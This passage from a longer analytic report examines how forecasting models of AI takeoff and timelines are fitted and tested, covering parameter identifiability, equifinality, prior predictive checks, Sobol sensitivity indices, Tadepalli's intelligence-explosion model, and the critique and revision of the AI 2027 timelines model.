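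The result depends on how the runs are scored. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the quality of the final results, ignoring the computing time each run used, they found a doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period and no acceleration. The measure based on computing time fits the model better, because taste in the model multiplies the value of each experiment. But the tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, and the AI did not have to choose which problem to work on. These differences from work inside an AI company could matter a lot. Lifland, who saw early results from the project, raised the parameter only from 2.1 to 2.3.

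Using the measured rate at which taste improves still requires guessing how well eight tasks represent real research. That is better than guessing the rate itself, because other researchers can test the new guess by adding tasks with slower feedback.

### Parameters that the data cannot separate

A parameter is identifiable if different values would lead to different observations. Several exponents in Tadepalli's model are not identifiable because the level of technology, *A*, has no natural unit. Suppose one researcher measures technology as *A* and another as *A*². The second researcher's values for η, μ and β are half as large, but both researchers predict the same efficiency gains and time horizons.

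This does no harm in Tadepalli's case, because whether progress accelerates depends only on ratios of the exponents, which data can fix.

A forecast can depend on a parameter that past data do not determine, such as λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated work. Suppose one modeller sets both λ and β to 1, and another sets both to 0.5. If research effort grows steadily, technology eventually grows at the same rate in both models, so even a long record of steady growth would not show which values are right. But if AI suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, progress would become ten times as fast in the first model and about three times as fast in the second.

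Many takeoff models simulate an abrupt jump in research effort. To estimate λ separately, researchers would need to observe the effects of such a change, for example when a company doubles the staff on one project and keeps staffing the same on a similar one.

### Different parameters, same past

Two sets of parameters may fit the existing data about equally well, even when data of the same kind could in principle distinguish them. Modellers call this equifinality. It matters most when the two sets make different predictions.

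Suppose researchers test AI's time horizon at the start of a year, after six months and after twelve, and find 1 hour, a little under 3 hours and 8 hours. One modeller fits an exponential curve in which every doubling takes 4 months. Another fits a curve in which the first doubling takes 4.4 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
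|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Month 6 | 2.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Month 12 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Month 24 | 64 hours | 170 hours |
| Reaches tasks of one working year (2,000 hours) | Month 44 | Month 30 |
| Reaches tasks of 125 working years | Month 72 | Month 38 |

At month 6 the curves are about 8% apart, too close to tell apart with a real test. In the version of METR's tests that Tadepalli used, only 15 tasks longer than four hours have measured human completion times. By month 24 the difference would be obvious, but on the faster curve AI would then be only six months from handling year-long tasks.

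The AI Futures Model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, and METR reports that changing this parameter could move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The dispute over the curves in *AI 2027* involved a similar question. Keeping only the best-fitting curve would hide most of this uncertainty. It is safer to run the model forward with every set of parameters that fits the data acceptably.

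METR's Thomas Kwa built a simpler model with eight parameters, partly to avoid extrapolating time horizons. It uses the growth of software efficiency directly. But Kwa calls the assumptions behind its inputs "basically educated guesses", and thinks it is probably infeasible to test the model against data from before 2026. The model's main effect is the automation of AI research, and very little of that happened before 2025.

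### Checking inputs before fitting

Modellers can catch some bad inputs without new data. In a prior predictive check, they run the model with their chosen input distributions before fitting it to data, and judge whether the results are believable.

The toy model would fail such a check. Its original distribution for *b*, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, had a median of 1.2, with 90% of draws between about 0.45 and 3.2. If the first doubling takes 12 months, a *b* of 0.45 means the tenth takes about six hours, and a *b* of 3.2 means it takes over 35,000 years. Neither result is obvious from the range itself. A modeller who saw those runs would narrow the distribution or change the equations.

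The check can turn into tuning if the modeller rejects runs because the headline result looks wrong. Rejecting runs that contradict known facts is different, because those facts are evidence. Epoch AI's filter on the Full Takeoff Model rejected runs for this second reason, but it still cut the median gap between partial and full automation fivefold, so modellers should publish results with and without such filters.

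Checking whole runs can also reveal implausible combinations of values. Kwa draws all eight inputs independently, which is simple but can produce such combinations. Suppose past growth shows that λ and β are equal, but only narrows their shared value to between 0.4 and 1. If a modeller draws each independently from that range, their ratio can be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.5. Growth then explodes in some runs and fizzles out in others, even though the data fix the ratio at 1.

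Tadepalli also draws inputs independently, reasoning that they come from unrelated data sources. But the growth of efficiency and the share of time-horizon growth due to software probably aren't independent, because both depend on how fast algorithms have improved. Their dependence can't change the headline result much. If the efficiency condition still holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%, both must hold in 41% to 56% of draws, compared with Tadepalli's 49%.

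Correlation between inputs matters more for extreme outcomes. Suppose a takeoff of under a year requires each of two inputs to fall in the fastest tenth of its distribution. That happens in 1% of draws if the inputs are independent, and in 10% if they always move together.

### "Almost any result one desires"

Economists have argued about simulations with unmeasured inputs for over fifty years. In *World Dynamics* (1971), the engineer Jay Forrester presented a computer model of population, industry, natural resources and pollution, in which growth eventually gave way to decline. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) was based on a related model by Dennis Meadows and colleagues. In a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement without Data", the economist William Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not drawn the relationships in his model from empirical studies.

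Nordhaus (1992) later noted that the debate found an eager audience because people were already worried about population growth, pollution and, after 1973, oil prices. Allen (1975), at the research organisation RAND, concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for their model.

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) responded formally to Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics*. In an interview in Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), Forrester compared the reviews of *World Dynamics* to those of a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who blamed most of his reviews on misunderstanding or an unwillingness to face the issues. Forrester had given a better defence of unmeasured inputs in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), where he argued that leaving an influence out of a model amounts to assuming it has no effect, which is probably the one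 value known to be wrong. This is a good reason to include a guess in a model, but it doesn't make the output any more reliable than the guess.

The most forceful version of the charge concerns models of climate change and the economy, which governments have used to estimate the cost of carbon emissions. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argues that modellers can choose equations and parameters so freely that they can get "almost any result one desires". The worst case is the function that converts warming into lost output, which Pindyck argues modellers make up because neither theory nor data support any particular version.

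Pindyck lists several replies from defenders of these models. They say that every model simplifies, that a complex problem needs some way to keep track of how its parts interact, and that Monte Carlo simulation can represent the uncertainty. They also argue that policymakers have no better alternative, since experts who give an opinion without a model are still using one in their heads, and it is better to write that model down.

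Pindyck responds to the point about Monte Carlo that nobody knows the right input distributions either. Pindyck had earlier compared three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and found that the value of preventing warming differed greatly between them. Pindyck accepts that models are useful for explaining how things interact and that policy has to rely on expert opinion, but objects to large models that make such opinion look like scientific results. Pindyck would combine expert opinion with simple models that outsiders can understand.

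The charge applies fully to the hazard functions in models of AI catastrophe, which have no more data behind them than Pindyck's example. The growth side of takeoff models has more support. Tadepalli reports that published central estimates of the returns to software research all lie between 0.8 and 4, which limits the results a modeller can get while staying consistent with the evidence.

But the remaining choices can still determine whether the model shows progress speeding up or slowing down. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth combines four published rates: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year. The first has half the weight because it measures efficiency in running AI, which is the quantity used in the model, while the others measure efficiency in training it. The weighted average gives returns of 1.07, just above the tipping point of 1. With equal weights, returns would be 0.92, and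 progress would slow down. If Tadepalli had dropped the lowest rate as an outlier and kept half the weight on the first, returns would be 1.24.

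## What does a sensitivity analysis show, and what does it miss?

Changing four weights moved Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to software research across the tipping point. Larger models have dozens of inputs, and it is rarely obvious which ones the result depends on. To find out, modellers use sensitivity analysis. They change the inputs and measure how much the output changes, or calculate how much of the output's spread would disappear if they knew an input exactly.

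### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts from the best-guess values, moves one input, records the effect, and puts that input back before moving the next. Davidson tested the Full Takeoff Model this way, moving each input from a conservative to an aggressive value. These inputs had the largest effects on the length of takeoff, in descending order:

1. the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task;
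2. the effective FLOP gap between that AI and AI that can do 20% of the tasks;
3. the penalty for parallel research (the exponent λ in the growth equation);
4. the returns to software research;
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy;
6. how strongly the tasks that still need people hold back research;
7. how far longer thinking time can replace a larger training run.

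Epoch AI, which coded the model, calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". The analysis is still informative because the top two inputs describe AI that nobody had built. Davidson's evidence for the gap was also contradictory, with comparisons between brains of different sizes suggesting about 100-fold and comparisons between successive AI models suggesting about 100,000-fold.

The ranking applies only to the length of takeoff. With the training requirement held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation earlier, because weaker AI starts speeding up research sooner. Changing one input can therefore increase one of a model's outputs and decrease another.

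The effect of one input can also depend on the values of the others. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reported that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by five years. At 0.7, doubling research effort makes progress about 62% faster, and at 0.1 only 7% faster. A reader who made the same change got a delay of three years with their own preferred settings and two years with the aggressive ones. Kannegieter, who wrote the critique, agreed that the five-year delay applied only to the best-guess settings. Under the aggressive settings, full automation arrives in 2027 instead of 2040, which leaves less time for a delay to build up.

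An analysis that changes one input at a time would show only one of those three delays, and it can miss an effect completely. Suppose both of Tadepalli's ratios, for efficiency and for capability, start at 0.8. Raising either one alone to 2 produces no explosion, because both must exceed 1, so someone who changed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, used geometry to show how little this method explores. Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible combinations fill a square for two inputs, a cube for three, and so on. A search that starts at the centre and moves one input at a time never gets more than half a unit away, so it stays inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. For an even number of inputs *n*, that ball fills

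(π/4)^(*n*/2) / (*n*/2)!

of the space. The share is 79% for two inputs, 8% for six and 0.25% for ten. For 33 inputs, the number METR counted in the AI Futures Model, it is less than a trillionth of 1%. Even these figures are generous, because the search covers only a few lines through the ball. Saltelli (2016) compares the ten-input case to "total blindness" about how the model behaves when all its inputs can move.

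The unexplored space does no harm if each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. But a modeller who changes only one input at a time cannot tell whether this is true.

### Splitting the variance among the inputs

Official guidance quoted in a talk by Tarantola (2010) recommends judging each input while all the others vary too. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, do this by dividing up the variance of the output. The first-order index of an input *x* is

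*S* = Var(E[*Y* | *x*]) / Var(*Y*).

Here *Y* is the output, and E[*Y* | *x*] is its average over all draws of the other inputs when *x* has a given value. If this average stays almost the same whatever the value of *x*, the index is close to 0. If *x* alone determines the output, the index is 1. Tadepalli writes the same quantity as

*S* = 1 − E(Var[*Y* | *x*]) / Var(*Y*),

which is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned *x* exactly and learned nothing else.

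Calculating those averages directly would take a separate simulation for every value of *x*. The pick-freeze method needs only pairs of runs. The computer draws a full set of inputs and runs the model, then keeps *x*, redraws everything else and runs the model again. The two runs share only *x*, so any tendency for their outputs to agree must come from it. If *Y*′ is the output of the second run, then, in the notation of *Multifidelity variance reduction for pick-freeze Sobol index estimation* (2013),

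*S* = Cov(*Y*, *Y*′) / Var(*Y*).

In Tadepalli's case, *Y* is 1 if a run produces a software intelligence explosion and 0 if it does not. Explosions occur in 49% of runs, so both runs would produce one in 24% of pairs if the two were unrelated, and in 49% if they always agreed. When the two runs share a rate of efficiency progress, both produce one in about 35% of pairs. That is 45% of the way from 24% to 49%, so the index is 0.45.

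An input's total effect includes its interactions with other inputs, which a first-order index leaves out. The modeller can calculate it by subtracting from 1 the share of variance that all the *other* inputs explain together. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) gives the number of model runs needed to estimate both kinds of index as *p* + 2 per draw, where *p* is the number of inputs. Tadepalli's model has six inputs, so it needs eight runs per draw, and these take little compute because the model is a pair of formulas. The AI Futures Model would need 35 runs per draw, each a full simulation.

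Readers can sometimes estimate first-order indices themselves. If the modeller publishes the individual draws, a reader can sort them by one input, divide them into bins and compare the average output in each bin. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) describes such methods and notes that estimating total effects takes far more draws.

### What drives Tadepalli's 49%

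The first two columns of this table come from Tadepalli. The third converts each index, *S*, into the standard deviation of the change in the explosion share from learning that input's value. This equals the square root of *S* × 0.49 × 0.51.

| Input | First-order index | Typical shift in the 49% if learned |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 0.45 | 34 percentage points |
| Growth of research staff | 0.11 | 17 points |
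| How quickly work thins out at longer task lengths | 0.02 | 7 points |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.02 | 7 points |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.01 | 5 points |
| Growth of the time horizon | 0.00 | Under 4 points |

Efficiency progress accounts for more of the variance than the other five inputs combined. Those five jointly explain 24%, so the total effect of efficiency progress is 76%. Inputs with small indices matter more than they appear to, because variance is a squared quantity. An input that explains 2% of the variance can still move the explosion share from 49% to 42% or 56%.

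The six indices add up to 0.61, so interactions account for the remaining 39% of the variance. Most of these involve efficiency progress, since its total effect exceeds its first-order index by 31 points. These interactions arise because the output is a yes or no. If efficiency progress is very slow, no value of the capability inputs can produce an explosion, so those inputs matter only when efficiency progress is fast enough.

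The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. When the draws are sorted by that rate, explosions occur in 0% of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth. Under Tadepalli's distribution, efficiency takes more than about 12.7 months to double in the slowest fifth and less than 6.5 months in the fastest. Someone with a firm view on that rate could arrive at a probability of explosion very different from 49%.

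Both percentages follow from the ranges of other inputs. The efficiency condition requires efficiency to grow faster than research staff. In the slowest fifth, efficiency grows by at most 0.66 a year, and Tadepalli allows staff growth no lower than 0.64, so almost no draw can pass. In the fastest fifth, efficiency grows by at least 1.29 a year and staff growth never exceeds 1.15, so every draw passes. Only the capability condition can then fail, and it holds in 85% of draws whatever the rate of efficiency progress.

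The 0% therefore depends on the range's lower end of 0.64, which Tadepalli did not base on a measurement. The two measured rates of staff growth at leading AI companies were 0.85 and about 0.88. Tadepalli set the upper end at 1.15 by also counting computing power for experiments as a research input, then set the lower end the same distance below the baseline on a logarithmic scale. If the range had extended down to 0.5, some of the slowest fifth would have exploded too.

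### The same equation with different ranges

An index measures the importance of an input together with the range that the modeller gave it. Suppose takeoff has two stages, and its length is the sum of the two. Each stage takes a number of months drawn uniformly from a range. The variance of a uniform distribution is proportional to the square of its width, so the first stage's index is

width₁² / (width₁² + width₂²).

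Three modellers agree that the first stage will take 18 months on average and the second 12, but they are confident about different things.

| First stage | Second stage | Index of first stage | Index of second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 30 months | 10 to 14 months | 97% | 3% |
| 6 to 30 months | 0 to 24 months | 50% | 50% |
| 16 to 20 months | 0 to 24 months | 3% | 97% |

An extra month in either stage lengthens takeoff by a month in all three cases. If the first modeller's range for the second stage is too narrow, the analysis will make the first stage look worth studying and the second look safe to ignore. Overconfidence about an input makes it look unimportant, so the analysis can draw attention away from the modeller's worst mistakes.

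The same arithmetic applies to Tadepalli's efficiency condition. The log of the efficiency ratio is the log of efficiency progress minus the log of staff growth. With the published ranges, efficiency progress accounts for 85% of the variance in that log ratio. If Tadepalli had given efficiency progress a spread as narrow as that of time-horizon growth, efficiency progress would account for 27%, and staff growth would be the input most worth measuring.

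There is a good argument that the spread should have been wider instead. Tadepalli averaged the error margins of the four published estimates of efficiency progress but did not account for the disagreement between the estimates. The lowest, 0.09 a year, is almost six standard deviations below the median on the log scale, so fewer than one draw in a hundred million would fall that low. That estimate counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing, which is a reason to exclude it, but Tadepalli used it to lower the median. It is hard to justify using it there while treating it as virtually impossible in the draws.

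Tadepalli's range for staff growth also leaves out the rate for the whole AI sector, where research and engineering staff have grown by only about 23% a year. If that is the right measure of research effort, the efficiency ratio is about 4 instead of 1.07, and the efficiency condition holds easily. The index of 0.11 reflects uncertainty about staff growth at the leading companies, but not about whether to count staff at those companies or across the sector.

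The low sensitivity index for time-horizon growth is probably right. Tadepalli used the doubling time since 2023, which was 131 days. The record from 2019 to 2025 gives 196 days, which is outside the chosen range, but using that slower rate would still leave the capability ratio well above 1, lowering it from 3.45 to about 2.3.

Saltelli's example from outside AI is the safety analysis for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, in the United States, which used 286 linked sub-models. The analysis assumed that water would take a long time to seep from the surface down to the waste. New evidence then suggested that the parameter for this flow might be too low by four orders of magnitude. A sensitivity analysis that varied the parameter only near its old value could not have shown how such a large change would affect the results.

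### Numbers and equations with no index

An input fixed at one value has a sensitivity index of zero, and modellers usually leave it out of the table. Such an input caused the failure of the biological anchors forecast, an influential estimate, drawing on comparisons with the brain, of when AI would match people. Davidson reused one of that forecast's numbers, a 2.5-year doubling time for software efficiency, and called it conservative because most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. A faster rate would have brought full automation forward by two to five years.

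An input that is varied in a sensitivity analysis can also depend on numbers that are held fixed. Davidson's figure of 1.25 for the returns to software research comes from dividing past software progress by past growth in research effort. If software had instead doubled every 1.25 years over the same period, this calculation would give returns of 2.5. A sensitivity analysis covers that possibility only if the range it uses for the returns includes 2.5.

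The weights on Tadepalli's four efficiency estimates are also fixed this way. With equal weights, the efficiency condition would hold in a little over 40% of draws instead of 56%, but the table of indices does not include the weights.

The published indices divide up only the uncertainty inside the model, so equations that the modeller left out have no index either. Tadepalli's model, for example, leaves out the limit that computing power places on experiments. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that this bottleneck would prevent an explosion whatever the six inputs are. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would then remove about 15% of the reader's uncertainty, instead of 45%. Learning whether the bottleneck exists would remove 32%.

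### Rare outcomes and linked inputs

Variance is also a poor measure for some questions about takeoff. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) explains that Sobol indices describe how an output varies around its mean, and suit medians and extreme outcomes less well. The Full Takeoff Model's takeoffs last about five years on average, but 1% of them last less than 0.3 years and 1% last more than 28. A 28-year takeoff contributes over 20 times as much to the variance as a 0.3-year one. Sobol indices for takeoff length would therefore mostly identify what makes takeoff very slow, although people who worry about safety care more about what makes it very fast.

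To address this, a modeller can use a yes-or-no output like Tadepalli's, setting *Y* to 1 if takeoff lasts less than a year and 0 otherwise, and calculate the indices for *Y*. The cut-off becomes another choice to report, and inputs that matter for one cut-off may not matter for another.

The standard indices also assume that inputs are independent, but Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation links several of them. For example, fast growth in spending on software research usually comes with fast growth in spending on hardware research. When two inputs are linked, learning one also reveals something about the other, so the modeller can't cleanly divide the output's variance between them. The modeller can still calculate a single index for the linked inputs as a group.

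### Choosing what to measure next

Despite these limits, a large index for a parameter is a good reason to collect data on it. Tadepalli concludes that measuring efficiency progress in the leading AI models would help most in judging whether an explosion is plausible. The best existing estimate of that progress is based on the prices of a small set of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. AI companies could improve on it by recording how much computing power each new model needs to reach a fixed score.

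Even a rough measurement of an input with a wide range can greatly reduce the uncertainty it contributes, because halving an input's standard deviation removes three quarters of its variance. The index does not account for the cost of the study, however, so a cheap measurement of the second most important input may be the better choice.

A large index also shows when a result depends mainly on one guess. If an assumed input explains most of the variance, the modeller should report the output for several values of that input, as Tadepalli did with the fifths. The 0% and 85% are more useful than the overall 49% because they show what someone would have to believe about efficiency to rule out an explosion or expect one.

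The indices are not a guide to what governments should control. Time-horizon growth has an index of 0.00 because Tadepalli considers it well measured, yet at the baseline values, cutting it by 71% would bring the capability ratio down to 1 and prevent an explosion. Tadepalli's recommendation that regulators target efficiency is based instead on how close the efficiency ratio is to the tipping point. At the baseline, a cut of about 6% would be enough.

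Tipping points like these, or Gan's threshold for the productivity of safety research, are useful to report alongside the indices because they do not depend on how wide anyone makes the input distributions.

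## How much of the result comes from the form of the model?

A sensitivity index measures the effect of an input within one set of equations. To find out how much of a forecast comes from the equations themselves, someone has to change them and rerun the model. The best-documented case is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A detailed critique of the model appeared two months later. The model's developers then corrected it, replaced it and reported how far the main changes moved the forecast.

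### The AI 2027 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This AI would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and would be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per engineer.

The simpler of their two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. They put the current horizon at 15 minutes and its doubling time at 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years.

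They also had to choose a curve. Lifland gave 45% weight to steady doubling, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. On the superexponential curve, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months.

This is the toy model's formula with *b* = 0.9. It takes about 10 doublings to get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's requirement, and about 16 to get to Lifland's.

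| Required horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

The full simulation then added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and sped up progress as AI began to help with research. Before either step, the choice of curve changed the wait by 16 months under Jurkovic's requirement and by three years under Lifland's.

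### What the critic found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. One objection was that the starting point hardly affects the superexponential curve. The curve's doubling times add up to at most 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so AI reaches an infinite time horizon by then wherever it starts. If today's AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, the curve would still reach ten-year tasks in month 45, eight months later than if it started from 15-minute tasks. With steady doubling, the same change would add over 13 years.

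Lifland and colleagues replied that the test shortens the starting horizon without also slowing the initial doublings. In their view, doublings get faster because AI becomes more capable, so a much weaker AI should start with much slower doublings. Extending the curve backwards on that assumption puts an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon about 160 years behind one with a 15-minute horizon.

The reply deals with the nanosecond example, but it also shows how much depends on the 10% figure. The original simulation fixed it at that value in every superexponential run, so a table of sensitivity indices would have left it out. Lifland gave it a range in May 2025. The group later preferred a median of 8%, which raises the 45-month limit to 56 months.

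Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI assistance sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. A coding error caused the discrepancy. The model assumed that AI multiplied the speed of research by about 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead and got 3.06. In the backwards run, this made the multiplier fall below 1, which would mean that earlier AI had slowed researchers down.

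With the error fixed, the superexponential curve fitted past time horizons much better and the steady curve fitted worse. The forecasters said the good fit was largely luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. They also warned against relying on such fits, since the record is short and noisy and combines three sets of tasks.

The hardest objection to answer was that many curves fit the same 11 data points. Titotal drew six such curves, each with a plausible explanation of which points to trust, and endorsed none of them.

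| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential curve, including AI's help with research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
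| Growth that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

Lifland and colleagues agreed with this part of the critique. Lifland also accepted that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts.

Readers could not easily check the fit, because the chart that the group circulated showed a simplified curve drawn separately from the model. This curve contained another coding error. Members of the group compared new AI systems with it and took the match as weak evidence for their forecast. They later apologised for the error, but pointed out that the model's central curve was lower in 2025, so comparing the new systems with that curve would have made the evidence for fast progress look stronger.

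### The argument for faster-than-exponential growth

If the data don't show which curve is right, the choice rests on theory. The forecasters' main argument for faster-than-exponential growth starts from the definition of the time horizon, which measures a task by how long it takes a person. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

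This is a good argument about the far end of the curve, provided success rates stay at or above 80% on extremely long tasks. It does not establish when the acceleration starts. The forecasters thought a sudden change just before the end was unlikely, so they expected acceleration earlier.

They also argued that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. In their view, going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction, which are useful in every long project. Titotal doubted that this would hold for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks.

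Titotal later pointed out that on the superexponential curve, AI goes from doing 1,000-year tasks to doing 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks. The model counts AI's help with research separately, so something else would have to cause this tenfold jump, but neither computing power nor staff numbers change much in five weeks.

Lifland estimated how hard each doubling would be, without looking at what his answers would imply. His estimates only partly supported the curve, which he found accelerated too much at short horizons relative to long ones. The group kept the curve because they found no equally simple formula that did better. Even so, they concluded that superexponential growth deserved more than the 45% weight they had originally given it.

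### Is a flawed model better than none?

Titotal was fine with rough models as an intellectual exercise, but objected to people basing major decisions on one with so little theoretical or empirical support. Lifland and colleagues replied that people cannot avoid assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive. Someone who goes to law school, for example, is betting that legal careers will last long enough to repay the cost. Refusing to estimate a date often means assuming that it is far away. They considered a flawed model combined with intuition better than intuition alone.

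The history of this model supports only part of that claim. The forecasters published their code, so titotal could find an error in it, which nobody could have done with a hunch. But the model was not more accurate than its maker's intuition. Before publication, Lifland distrusted its results and set his own median at 2030, later than the median of either method. He has since said that 2030 looks closer to the truth than the model's date.

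### What the corrections changed

The coding error alone had made Lifland's median about nine months too early. After the group addressed all the bugs and weaknesses that titotal and another critic had identified, and made a few small improvements, the median in the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

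In December 2025 the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model. With every parameter at its median, the old superexponential curve gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The forecasters divided the five-year difference as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
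| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

The two years in the second row have two main causes. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would permanently improve twice as fast, even though new ideas get harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to full automation. The coding error explains about half of that overestimate, and a more cautious choice of interpolation explains the rest.

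So roughly one year of the shift came from parameters and four from modelling choices. This split is imprecise because projected growth in computing power and staff could count as either. The total shift also depends on the starting point. It is 3.25 years when measured from the old model's steady-doubling curve, which gave September 2028.

Any such division can also depend on the order of the changes. In the first table above, moving from 29 months (Jurkovic's requirement, superexponential curve) to 73 months (Lifland's requirement, steady doubling) takes two changes. If the curve changes first, it adds 16 of the 44 extra months and the requirement adds 28. If the requirement changes first, the curve adds 36 and the requirement adds 8. The form therefore accounts for more than twice as many months in the second order as in the first, so a modeller who publishes only one order can make it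 look much more or less important.

The forecasters said the modelling changes had affected their views more than new evidence about AI had. A reader who saw only the new dates could easily have concluded that AI progress had slowed. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objects to substantial errors in news coverage of the change, including in an article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

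### From time horizons to coding uplift

The new model still used a time horizon to set the point at which AI could replace a company's coders. In August 2026 the group added two other ways to set that point. It prefers the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the amount above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would correspond to full automation of coding. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

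The finishing threshold therefore matters less. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure that the full model implies, adds less than four months, whereas requiring AI to reach a 125-year horizon instead of a one-year horizon made a difference of 14 months.

The result now depends more on the starting point, which is the current uplift. Kokotajlo had considered estimates of it from 1.2 to 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, the wait is 33 months at an uplift of 1.2 and 13 months at 4. Better measurement could narrow that gap, but it could not reduce the uncertainty about the required time horizon.

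The third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level that the forecasters guess would correspond to automated coding. Kokotajlo chose his inputs for all three methods before seeing the resulting dates. The dates came out very close together, which made him somewhat more confident. Some added confidence is reasonable, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one person chose all the inputs and the three methods share the rest of the AI Futures Model, including its projections of computing power.

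### Removing a mechanism

Switching off a mechanism and rerunning the model is a direct test of what that mechanism contributes. Removing superexponential growth from the old model delays the superhuman coder by 20 months, from January 2027 to September 2028. In the December 2025 model with Kokotajlo's settings, the same change delays automated coding by five years, to 2034.

Kokotajlo was not sure the second comparison was fair, because he had chosen the required time horizon with a superexponential curve in mind and might have chosen a different one for steady doubling. If he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, steady doubling led to automated coding in 2030. A removal test should therefore include two results, one with the other parameters unchanged and one after the modeller recalibrates them.

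It should also show the whole distribution. When titotal removed AI's help in research from Lifland's second method, the most likely date barely moved, but the median came four years later.

METR's simpler model leaves out superexponential growth in time horizons, research taste as a separate skill, and any point at which AI can do all the research. Thomas Kwa, who built it, also assumes that speed at one task cannot make up for slowness at another. These choices should all delay automation, though Kwa's way of combining labour and computing power speeds it up. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032, and Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

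That conclusion applies to when automation arrives but not to what happens next, because the AI Futures Model's fast takeoffs depend on AI surpassing people in research taste, and Kwa leaves this out.

### Comparing with a trivial extrapolation

An elaborate model should also be compared with the simplest calculation that uses the same data. At the middle of Kwa's input ranges, AI could automate 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, and effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year (fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from chips). Kwa's curve linking effective compute to automation requires roughly two million times more effective compute for 99% automation. If growth stays at 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until late 2031.

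This calculation includes no feedback from AI to research but gives nearly the same date as the full simulation. In Kwa's model, automation speeds up research, but ideas get harder to find and chip growth slows after 2029, and these effects seem to roughly cancel out. The 2032 date therefore comes mainly from current growth rates and the assumed automation curve, so it is not evidence that AI will accelerate its own development. Someone who rejects the feedback loop would still have little reason to reject the date.

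### Running several models side by side

Lifland and Jurkovic's original forecast already contained a small comparison of models. Their second method started from the date when AI would match the best human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and added estimates of the time needed to close the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch supplied their own values for this method.

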